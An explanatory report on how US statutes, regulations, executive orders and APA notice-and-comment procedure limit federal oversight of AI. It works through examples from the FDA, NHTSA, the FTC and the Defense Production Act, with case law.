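# How US federal rulemaking limits and shapes the oversight of AI

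## Statutes, regulations, guidance and executive orders

Federal rulemaking is the process by which US federal agencies write binding rules under powers granted by Congress. Congress passes a statute that sets an aim and names an agency. The agency works out the detail in a regulation, which a court can strike down if it goes beyond the statute or if the agency skipped a required step. In 2025, agencies issued 2,441 regulations while Congress passed 68 laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026).

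By early December 2026, Congress had enacted no general statute on the most capable AI models, so the executive branch had relied on older statutes, presidential orders, guidance and voluntary agreements. How far these tools reach depends on the same long-standing rules of legal authority that apply to other federal action.

### The order of authority

The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress and executive power to the President, and no statute, regulation, guidance or executive order can override it. A statute is a law that Congress has passed and the President has signed, or that Congress has passed over the President's veto. A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under a power that a statute gives it (lawyers call this grant of power a delegation). A regulation binds the public as a statute does, but only if the statute behind it is valid and authorizes it.

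Federal law also outranks state law, so a valid federal statute or regulation can displace, or preempt, a state one. This matters for AI because New York and California passed laws on the most capable models before the federal government did. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress that would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws.

Guidance, which ranks lowest, is an agency's statement of how it reads the law or what it plans to do. Companies often follow it because it shows them what the agency is likely to enforce, but it does not bind them. Vehicle-safety law is unusually explicit about this. Under a clause that Congress added in 2015, in the U.S. Code section *Standards*, the Secretary of Transportation cannot bring an enforcement action against a manufacturer merely for ignoring a safety guideline and must allege a violation of a statute, standard or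 regulation.

### Agencies and where their rules appear

An agency is a government body, outside Congress and the courts, that carries out statutes. Many agencies belong to an executive department, such as Commerce or Transportation, led by a secretary whom the President appoints and can dismiss at any time. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes vehicle-safety rules, is part of the Department of Transportation.

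An independent commission has several heads instead of one. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has five commissioners on staggered seven-year terms, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), and no more than three may come from one party. Congress had also allowed the President to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", as quoted in NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that restriction by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The President can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The commissions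 keep their several members and their own statutes, but they now differ much less from departments.

Agencies of both kinds publish their proposed and final rules, with their reasons, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Most executive orders appear there too. The Code of Federal Regulations gathers the general and permanent rules by subject and leaves out the explanations. A reader can look up what a company must do today in the Code, but needs the Federal Register to learn why the agency chose a particular requirement and what objectors said.

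### The Administrative Procedure Act and three questions

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure for making regulations. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) explain in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and responds to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. An agency must repeat these steps to change or repeal the rule. The Act exempts "interpretive rules" and "general statements of policy", so an agency can issue guidance without following these steps, which is a large part of its appeal when the agency wants to act quickly. The Act also lets people challenge agency actions in court.

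To survive a court challenge, a rule must meet all three of the following requirements. Congress must have given the agency the power to make the rule, the agency must have followed the required procedure, and it must have examined the evidence and explained how that evidence led to the rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a decision that fails the third requirement is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A rule that nearly everyone thinks wise still fails if Congress never gave the agency the power to make it, and a rule that the statute clearly authorizes can fail because the agency did not ask for comments when it should have.

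### From an aim to a number: the rear-view camera

Vehicle safety is a familiar and clear example of this division of labor. A statute dating back to 1966 directs the Secretary of Transportation to set motor vehicle safety standards. Each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need, and be "stated in objective terms".

In February 2008, Congress also directed the Secretary, through the Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act, to expand the driver's field of view behind the vehicle to reduce deaths and injuries from reversing, particularly among small children and disabled people. Congress did not specify a distance, image size or response time. It set a deadline of 36 months, which the Secretary could extend by explaining the delay to Congress.

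NHTSA began the rulemaking with an advance notice (NHTSA, 2009), then proposed specifying an area immediately behind the vehicle that the driver must be able to see when in reverse (NHTSA, 2010). It published the final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (NHTSA, 2014), on April 7, 2014, about three years past the original deadline, following two comment periods and two public meetings. The rule's numerical requirements are now in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility*.

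| | What Congress wrote in 2008 | What the agency wrote in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What the driver must see | "areas behind the motor vehicle" | A zone 10 feet wide and 20 feet long. Testers mark it with seven cylinders, each 0.8 m high, the farthest 6.1 m behind the bumper |
| How large it must look | No figure | The three farthest cylinders must average at least 5 minutes of arc in width (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), and none may fall below 3 |
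| How quickly | No figure | Within 2.0 seconds of the start of a "backing event" |
| By what means | Mirrors, sensors, cameras or other technology | A "rearview image", which the agency expected manufacturers to supply with a camera and a screen |

The Code also sets the test conditions, including a full fuel tank and light of between 7,000 and 10,000 lux on the roof. This detail helps meet the requirement that a standard be "stated in objective terms", since two laboratories that test the same car should get the same result. The agency chose the 2.0-second requirement, but it is binding because Congress, in the U.S. Code, prohibited anyone from manufacturing for sale, selling or importing a new vehicle that fails an applicable standard.

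The rule shows that a mandate from Congress can justify a regulation even when the agency's own main estimate puts its costs above its benefits. NHTSA counted an average of 267 deaths a year in reversing accidents, 31 percent of them children under five. It expected about 73 percent of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 even without the rule. It estimated that equipping the rest would prevent 13 to 15 deaths a year and cost $546 million to $620 million annually, against benefits it valued at $265 million to $396 million.

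NHTSA went ahead anyway. Congress had ordered it to address reversing accidents, which left it some choice about how to reduce deaths from them but very little about whether to try. Its research had found that mirrors or sensors alone gave little or no measurable safety benefit. NHTSA also said that the monetary estimates did not fully capture the value of protecting people too young to understand the danger.

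Congress can also divide the work differently. In the same 2008 Act, it wrote one rule entirely by itself: a car with an automatic transmission, made for sale after September 1, 2010, must not shift out of "park" unless the driver presses the brake. For power windows that reverse when they meet an obstruction, it asked the Secretary only to consider a standard, and to report the reasons if none followed. A brake requirement can stay in a statute for decades without much harm, but a test for AI models might be out of date within a year or two. That is the usual argument for leaving such details to an agency, which can amend a regulation without waiting for a new law.

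### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the President. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the President a general power to issue them, though everyone accepts that the power exists. According to *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress (Richards, 2021), an order has legal effect only if the President is using a power from the Constitution or a statute. The President's own constitutional powers mostly concern the armed forces and foreign relations, so orders about domestic matters tend to rely on statutes.

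The leading case on the limits of presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had earlier rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional. Courts now rely mainly on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the President acts against the will of Congress.

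An executive order can bind private companies if a statute authorizes it. The Defense Production Act lets the President allocate materials and require firms to prioritize national defense contracts. President Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry processors operating during the pandemic. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the same Act to require developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and safety tests.

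Without such a statute, the President can still direct how agencies use the powers they already have. An executive order can set enforcement priorities, start work on a regulation, or change how the government buys things. For example, an order of July 2025 put conditions on federal purchases of large language models, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Such an order cannot create a new duty for a company. Richards notes that the APA does not let courts review the President's own actions directly, but that people can challenge the agency that carries out an order.

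Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. If the order's reporting requirement had been in a final regulation, his administration would ordinarily have needed a new rulemaking to remove it.

His own order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, stays well within these limits. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register, imposes duties on officials, including the Secretary of the Treasury and the Director of the National Security Agency. It offers developers a voluntary framework under which they may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section on those models expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. That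 was a policy choice, but a President who wanted to impose either requirement would first have had to find a statute that allowed it.

### Frontier models and the kinds of oversight at stake

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but a legal duty requires a more precise definition. Bills often set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can calculate this amount in advance, but it only roughly indicates what the model can do. Executive Order 14409 instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one that reaches a threshold on tests of its cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

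The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not set the threshold but gave officials 60 days to do so. As with rear-view cameras, one document states the aim and leaves the detail to specialists. But here the President set the task, not Congress, and the benchmarking is classified, while the 2.0-second figure for cameras is public.

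Oversight of such models can take several forms. The lightest is reporting, in which a developer tells the government what it is training, what its tests found, or what went wrong. Testing is more demanding because someone outside the company needs access to the model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provide for access to major new models before and after release. An audit covers the company as well as the model, and checks whether the company's security and safety procedures match its claims. Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until the government agrees. An order to stop applies to a particular model or activity, which may already be in use. In 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

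Reporting, testing and audits can all be voluntary, in which case the government needs little more than willing companies and money from Congress. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. To compel any of this, the government needs a statute, and usually a regulation that can survive the three questions. Licensing needs the most statutory authority, because it forbids by default something that companies are now free to do. An order to stop also needs a statute, but it may be an old one that Congress wrote for other products.

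## How a statute gives an agency power, and what existing statutes reach in AI

In most grants of power to an agency, Congress states an aim, identifies who must obey, describes the event or finding that allows the agency to act (the trigger), and lists what the agency may then do. Congress may also set a deadline. Penalties are usually in a different part of the same act.

Congress passed a compact example in 1976, a clause on banned medical devices that now comes directly after *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code.

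| Part | In the clause on banned devices |
|---|---|
| Aim | To remove devices that deceive people or carry an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury |
| Regulated party | Companies that make or sell devices for human use |
| Trigger | A finding by the Secretary of Health and Human Services on "all available data and information". If a new label could cure the problem, the maker must first have had time to change it |
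| Power | To start a proceeding for a regulation that bans the device, or one use of it |
| Deadline | None |
| Penalty | Set elsewhere in the statute: a seller of a banned device risks seizure, an injunction or prosecution |

A statute's choice of verb affects whether an agency has to act. The Secretary "may initiate" a ban, and so may also decline to. In a nearby provision on faster reviews, Congress required action by writing that the Secretary "shall issue guidance" within a year of December 13, 2016. People can sue an agency that misses such a deadline, but a court will normally order it only to act, without dictating the result.

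For AI, the first problem is often whether the condition that triggers the power is met. The Secretary's finding must concern a device, so the Secretary cannot use this power to ban software that falls outside the legal definition of a device, however dangerous the software is.

### Specific, general and hybrid delegations

Grants also differ in how precisely Congress identifies the rules it wants. In *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (2025), the law professors Hickman and Wildermuth sort these grants into three types.

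Congress grants specific authority when it tells an agency to write rules on a particular topic. The wording can still be loose. In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress told the Secretary of Health and Human Services to "establish criteria for the certification of health plans as qualified health plans", and listed eight criteria as a minimum. A committee of New York tax lawyers counted 550 such grants in the tax code.

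General authority, which lawyers also call "housekeeping" authority, is not tied to a specific topic. It typically appears once in a statute, among the administrative provisions. For example, the Treasury may "prescribe all needful rules and regulations for the enforcement of" the tax code. The food and drug statute similarly authorizes regulations for its "efficient enforcement".

A hybrid has the open wording of a housekeeping clause but sits inside a provision on a specific subject. One example is the Clean Air Act's section on engines in boats, heavy equipment and other off-road machines. Congress named the pollutants and the factors to weigh, then allowed such "regulations as may be necessary to determine compliance with, and enforce, standards" under that section.

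The type of grant affects how much discretion a court will allow the agency. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, but the Supreme Court left agencies some discretion where Congress has delegated it. Hickman and Wildermuth argue that specific and hybrid grants do delegate it. In their view, a court should set the limits of such a grant and then check only that the agency reasoned sensibly within them. When an agency relies on a housekeeping clause, they say, the court should decide for itself what the rest of the statute requires and strike down a rule that adds anything new. They point out that every example the Court gave of delegated discretion was specific or hybrid, including a nuclear safety provision that required regulators to define the phrase "contains a defect which could create a substantial safety hazard".

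The courts have not adopted this proposal's labels. The Supreme Court did not mention housekeeping clauses as a category in its opinion, and other scholars read the opinion as leaving more room for implied discretion. Congress also wrote many statutes when judges treated all three types alike, so it may have expected a housekeeping clause to give an agency real power. Hickman and Wildermuth accept that Congress did not follow the old drafting conventions carefully, but they think those conventions are easier to apply than the improvised approaches they see in the lower courts.

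If this view is right, an agency that relied on a housekeeping clause to make developers test AI models would be in a weak position, because it would have to persuade a judge that the statute required the tests even without a rule.

### Medical devices and changes planned in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has some of the strongest authority over AI of any federal agency, because makers of most moderate-risk and high-risk medical devices need its permission before selling them. But this authority covers only devices, and Congress removed some kinds of software from the definition of a device in 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), these include administrative software, wellness apps unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, and some tools that advise a doctor who can check the reasoning independently.

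The FDA still regulates many AI products. It has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most came through 510(k), a route in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

The system is designed for devices that stay much as they were when the agency reviewed them. A maker generally has to file again after a significant change, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers describe future changes in advance, so that the agency could review the plan together with the product. But the statute required a supplemental application for changes that affect an approved device's safety or effectiveness, and an agency cannot waive a statutory requirement by publishing guidance.

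Congress gave the agency this authority in December 2022 through § 360e–4, which overrides the older requirement for any change consistent with an approved plan. For a plan covering a device on the 510(k) route, the device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, and it must still be substantially equivalent to the product its maker compared it with. A company therefore cannot sell an unfinished device on the promise of an update.

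The Secretary may also require labels, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the changed device does not work as intended. Another company that wants to show its own product is equivalent can compare it only with the original version, so changes the FDA never reviewed individually do not become the baseline for the next product.

Congress did not mention AI in this provision, and it left open what a plan should contain. The FDA addressed that in guidance, which it issued in draft in April 2023 and in final form in December 2024. The title page of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is marked "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025, recommends that a maker describe the planned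 modifications, explain how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The guidance also covers when a modification still needs a new submission, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

Makers can propose a different kind of plan, but the FDA decides whether to accept it, so few have much reason to depart from the recommendations.

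Few companies have used the plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. The researchers could not tell what was holding companies back, and the process seemed accessible even to makers with little experience.

Generative AI is harder to fit into FDA device regulation. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such a device may run on a foundation model, a general model that another company trained. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the other company's update to that model can change the device without any decision by the device's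 maker.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on these problems and took comments until October 19. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), one idea in it is a voluntary file through which foundation model developers could give the agency confidential information about their models. The word "voluntary" suggests the FDA is unsure it could demand this information from a company that sells no device. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not even draft guidance, and it expressly leaves open whether the approaches it discusses fit the FDA's existing powers.

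A developer that offers a chatbot for general use will usually fall outside the medical device rules, even if many people ask the chatbot about their symptoms, because the legal definition of a device depends on what the maker intends the product for.

### Automated driving

Vehicle makers certify for themselves that each vehicle meets the federal standards. They can sell it without prior approval from NHTSA, which checks and enforces compliance afterwards. A company can therefore put a new automated driving system on the road without asking the agency, as long as the vehicle complies.

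NHTSA's proposed rule *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) describes an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can together perform all the real-time functions of driving on a sustained basis. Once an ADS is in a car, the vehicle safety statute covers it like any other part. But NHTSA wrote its standards for cars with human drivers. In a multi-year research project, the agency examined 81 of them to see how they could apply to automated vehicles.

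The agency has been removing the mismatches a few at a time. It asked for comments on the problem in 2018, and in 2022 it issued a final rule on protecting occupants during a crash in vehicles without manual controls. The later proposals concern standards meant to prevent crashes, as Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains. The March 2026 proposal would drop the requirement to display the selected gear in a vehicle that no person can drive. The display exists to stop drivers from shifting into the wrong gear, and an automated system does not need it.

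NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* lists further proposals on wipers, defrosting and tire placards, and one to end the requirement for a brake pedal in such vehicles. The vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance. As of June 2026, none of these proposals was a final rule.

All of this removes requirements without setting a minimum for how well the software must drive. In December 2020, NHTSA asked for comments on a framework for judging how well it drives, and by June 2026 the agency had begun to develop performance standards. The obstacle is that the statute requires standards to be stated in objective terms. A stopping distance easily meets that requirement, but it is much harder to write a repeatable test of whether a car behaves sensibly when a child may be about to step out from behind a parked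 van.

Until it has a standard, the agency relies on its power over defects, which lets it investigate unsafe behavior and oversee recalls. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month to change their software. The agency can use this power to get a system corrected quickly, but usually only after the system has failed on a public road.

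Under the statute, once a federal standard is in force, a state's standard for the same aspect of performance must be identical to it. No federal standard covers how an automated system drives, so that clause does not yet stop a state from writing its own.

The statute covers vehicles and their equipment. A company that trains a general-purpose model does not take on duties under it merely because a carmaker might build on the model.

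### The FTC Act: broad coverage, slow rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" across most of the economy. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can enforce the ban against for-profit AI developers, but not against banks or most nonprofits.

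The commission mostly applies this law one company at a time. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The commission can bring cases like this against companies that deploy AI carelessly or lie about it.

It is less clear that existing statutes apply to a developer whose customers misuse a general tool. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce detailed fake product reviews. The commission obtained a consent order, then set it aside under new leadership in December 2025, although the statute had not changed.

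The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the broad prohibition. It can seek fines when a company violates an existing order against it or a rule that already defines the forbidden practice. In principle, a rule on AI would therefore add considerably to the FTC's power by letting it seek fines for a first breach.

Congress made such rules hard to write. Under a procedure it created in 1975, the commission must do more than the Administrative Procedure Act requires:

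- It publishes an advance notice, invites comments and sends the notice to the committees of Congress that oversee it.
- Before it proposes a rule, it must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent".
- It must offer an informal hearing, at which interested people can cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts that matter to the outcome.
- Its final rule must define the unfair or deceptive practice specifically, and a court will check that substantial evidence supports it.

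A larger rule needs an economic analysis at the proposal stage as well. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's "click to cancel" rule on subscriptions because the commission had skipped that analysis.

For frontier AI, having to show that a practice is prevalent may be a bigger obstacle than the delay. Only a few companies train the largest models, and the harms that worry people most have not yet happened. The FTC would struggle to show a widespread pattern of harms that policymakers want to prevent entirely.

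The commission has tried to avoid the 1975 procedure. Its 2024 ban on noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival, relied on a short clause in the FTC Act that lets it make rules to carry out the statute. A federal appeals court had accepted that clause as a source of binding rules in 1973, but a Texas district court held in *Ryan, LLC v. FTC* (2024) that it was a housekeeping clause and could not support such a rule. Hickman and Wildermuth cite the case as a sign that some judges want to reopen the question. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. The same clause would be a weak legal basis for rules on AI models.

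### The 2024 proposal that AI developers report to the government

The government came closest to a standing duty on developers of large general-purpose models under the Defense Production Act of 1950. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) to carry out the reporting requirement in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. A company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it was doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

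- running any AI training that used more than 10^26 computational operations
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and internal networking faster than 300 gigabits per second

A cluster at the cluster threshold, running at its theoretical peak, would reach the other threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their peak, so a month is more realistic. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that all new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

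After a notification, the bureau would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover four topics:

- the company's training activities, and how it protected them from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself), and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities, and what the company did about them
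- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

The bureau would have kept the answers confidential. It could have demanded the results of a company's red-team tests, but the proposal did not require a company to run any. The proposal also did not set a level of risk above which a company would have to stop.

The legal theory started from a clause that lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. Congress specified that this power includes studies of the "capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense". The bureau argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software already use AI and that more capable models would improve their products, so the government needs to know which companies can build such models. It said the government also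 needs to know about safety tests, because the military cannot rely on a model that fails unpredictably, and about security, because an enemy might disable or manipulate one. Finally, it said the government needs to know about models' dangerous abilities so that it can prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use them.

The early steps look sound, since counting the companies able to build an important technology is an ordinary industrial study. The last step is harder to defend. If the government may ask about any ability that an adversary could misuse, it may ask almost anything about any powerful technology. But the clause is about gathering information, and Congress worded it broadly. It would probably count as a hybrid under Hickman and Wildermuth's test, with open wording inside a provision on a particular subject, and that would help it in court.

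The bureau had already used the power without a regulation. On January 26, 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer a demand under this clause risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024. President Trump rescinded the order before the bureau issued a final rule, and none followed. The rescission removed the instruction to collect the information but did not change the clause in the Act, so a later President could use it again with a new order if Congress keeps renewing it. Most of the Act's powers, including this one, have an expiry date.

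### What no existing statute clearly covers

The gap is easiest to see by following a general-purpose model from training to release.

| Step | Nearest existing power | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Questions under the Defense Production Act | Any need for permission, or any safety rule for the run |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | A demand for existing results under the same Act; FTC action over false claims about them | A duty to test, and a result that counts as failing |
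| Using the model inside the company | Questions under the same Act | Any limit on what the company lets the model do |
| Releasing it to the public | FTC action, mostly after harm; FDA and NHTSA powers over products in their fields | Review before release |
| Publishing the weights | Export-control law, for some transfers abroad | A general duty to assess the risk first, though a company cannot recall published weights |
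| Reporting a serious incident | Duties on makers of devices and vehicles | A general duty on the model's developer |

Someone who thinks existing law is enough could object to the table's focus, because harm comes from how people use AI, and an agency that understands the use often already oversees it. The FDA understands the harm a missed tumor can do, and a new AI regulator would have to learn it. Existing powers can also reach further than they first appear to. For years the FTC had no general rule on data security, yet it brought dozens of cases against companies with careless security, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld its authority to do so in a case against the hotel group Wyndham. The FTC could try the same with a developer that releases a model without reasonable safeguards. The government would stay informed through the Defense Production Act, and Congress would avoid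 writing fixed rules into law for a technology that changes every few months.

The Congressional Research Service reports that some observers of medical AI consider the FDA's powers adequate, citing their flexibility. Others disagree, and Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new authority to monitor AI devices after sale.

The argument works well for ordinary consumer harm, but much less well for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. That person would not be buying a medical device or a car, and an FTC case would come only after the harm. The commission developed its data security standard over many years and many breaches, an approach that doesn't help when the first serious failure must be prevented. A new majority can also quickly abandon a theory that rests on a few cases, as happened in Rytr. Even the FDA, with its long experience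 and strong powers, needed an act of Congress before it could let makers of approved devices skip a filing.

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, two researchers who favor restrictions on dangerous models, reach a firmer conclusion about licensing. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), they conclude that Congress would have to pass a new statute before the government could require developers to get approval to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it online, because courts expect clear authorization for a power of that size. They allow that emergency powers might let the government restrict a dangerous model in a true emergency, but the approval system they describe is meant to work long before one begins.

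## How a rule is made: proposal, comment and final rule

An agency that has a valid grant of power must still use it in the way the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) prescribes. The core of the procedure is section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. The section is short, but judges have read many further requirements into it since 1946, and an agency that follows only its text will often lose in court.

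### From notice to final rule

The agency begins by publishing a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register. The notice must cite the agency's legal authority, explain how people can take part, and either set out the proposed rule or describe the issues. Congress has amended the statute to mention regulations.gov, the website where the government collects comments, as the current text on CustomsMobile shows.

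In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency cannot base a rule on technical studies it has kept from the public, because people cannot usefully criticize data they have not seen. The same court applied this to a new technology in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had written rules for internet service over power lines, which can interfere with amateur radio, and had released its staff's studies of the interference with parts blacked out. The court ordered it to release the missing parts and take comments on them. Section 553 does not mention evidence, and Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote separately that this duty to disclose has little basis in the text of the APA, so it may not last.

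For now, the need to disclose the evidence behind a proposed rule would complicate a rule on frontier models. An agency might want to set a threshold using a developer's confidential test results, or a classified benchmark like the one under Executive Order 14409. Unless an exception to notice and comment applied, the agency would have to find a way to show the public enough of that evidence to challenge it.

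The agency then opens a comment period. Section 553 sets no minimum length, though presidents since 1993 have told agencies to allow 60 days in most cases. Anyone may comment, including foreign companies and people with no stake in the outcome. The agency must accept "written data, views, or arguments" (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*), but it can choose whether to hold a hearing.

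The agency must publish the final rule with "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Few of these statements are still concise, because courts expect the agency to answer every significant comment, meaning one that would call for a change in the rule if it were correct. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), an appeals court in New York refused to enforce an FDA rule on smoked fish. Commenters had warned that the required heat and salt would make smoked whitefish unsellable. The FDA did not answer them and had not disclosed the studies behind the requirements.

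Agencies weigh comments by their substance, not their number. An agency may answer ten thousand copies of one letter in a single paragraph, but a two-page comment from an engineer who has found a mistake in a test method can lead it to redo its tests.

A final rule normally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, which gives people time to comply or sue. The wait does not apply to a rule that lifts a restriction. Congress also exempted some rules from notice and comment, including those for which the agency has "good cause" to skip it.

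The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the steps for issuing a rule also apply to amending or repealing one. Members of the public can petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule, but the agency may refuse.

### How far a final rule may depart from the proposal

The final rule may differ from the proposal, since comments would be pointless if the agency could never act on them. But if it differs too much, the people it affects will not have had a chance to comment on the changes. Courts therefore ask whether the final rule is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which in practice means whether an affected person could have anticipated the change.

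The best-known example involves chocolate milk. The Department of Agriculture proposed new limits on the foods that a federal nutrition program for mothers and young children would pay for. The department discussed the sugar in cereal and juice at some length, but proposed to keep flavored milk on the list, where it had long been. Dozens of commenters asked the department to remove flavored milk, and it did. In *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985), an appeals court ruled for the chocolate makers because the proposal had given them no reason to defend flavored milk.

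A complete reversal can pass the test more easily than an addition like that, because anyone who reads a proposal knows that the agency might drop it. The Labor Department once proposed that companies supplying home-care workers be required to pay them overtime, then decided the opposite. The Supreme Court upheld the outcome in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007).

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on reporting by AI developers shows where the limit might fall. The department could safely have raised its computation threshold or asked for annual instead of quarterly reports. But if the final rule had required companies to run red-team tests, rather than just report the results of any they had run, a developer could have argued that the proposal gave no notice of that requirement. The department would then have needed a second proposal and another round of comments.

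Agencies protect themselves by listing alternatives and asking open questions in the notice. The test also gives them a reason to settle most of the policy before they publish the proposal, because late changes are risky. This makes early conversations with the agency more valuable to those who can get them.

### Whether the agency's reasons hold up

Courts also review an agency's reasoning, under the APA's ban on "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned NHTSA, the agency that later wrote the rear-camera rule. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect occupants without any action on their part. It expected the requirement to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981, carmakers planned to equip nearly all of their cars with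 automatic belts that occupants could detach. NHTSA, under a new administration, decided that it could no longer count on much benefit and repealed the requirement.

The Supreme Court overturned the repeal. NHTSA had not discussed requiring airbags, the obvious alternative if detachable belts would not work. The Court explained that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, overlooks an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect expertise. It applied this test to the repeal just as it would to a new rule, so an agency that wants to deregulate must also explain its reasoning.

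An agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The Supreme Court held this by five votes to four in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The FCC had tolerated isolated swear words on television for years, then began to treat even a single one as indecent. An agency must explain more if the change rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. The case involved an enforcement order, but courts apply its holding to rules too. A new President's officials can therefore reverse a rule on AI partly because they weigh risk and cost differently, provided that they are open about it.

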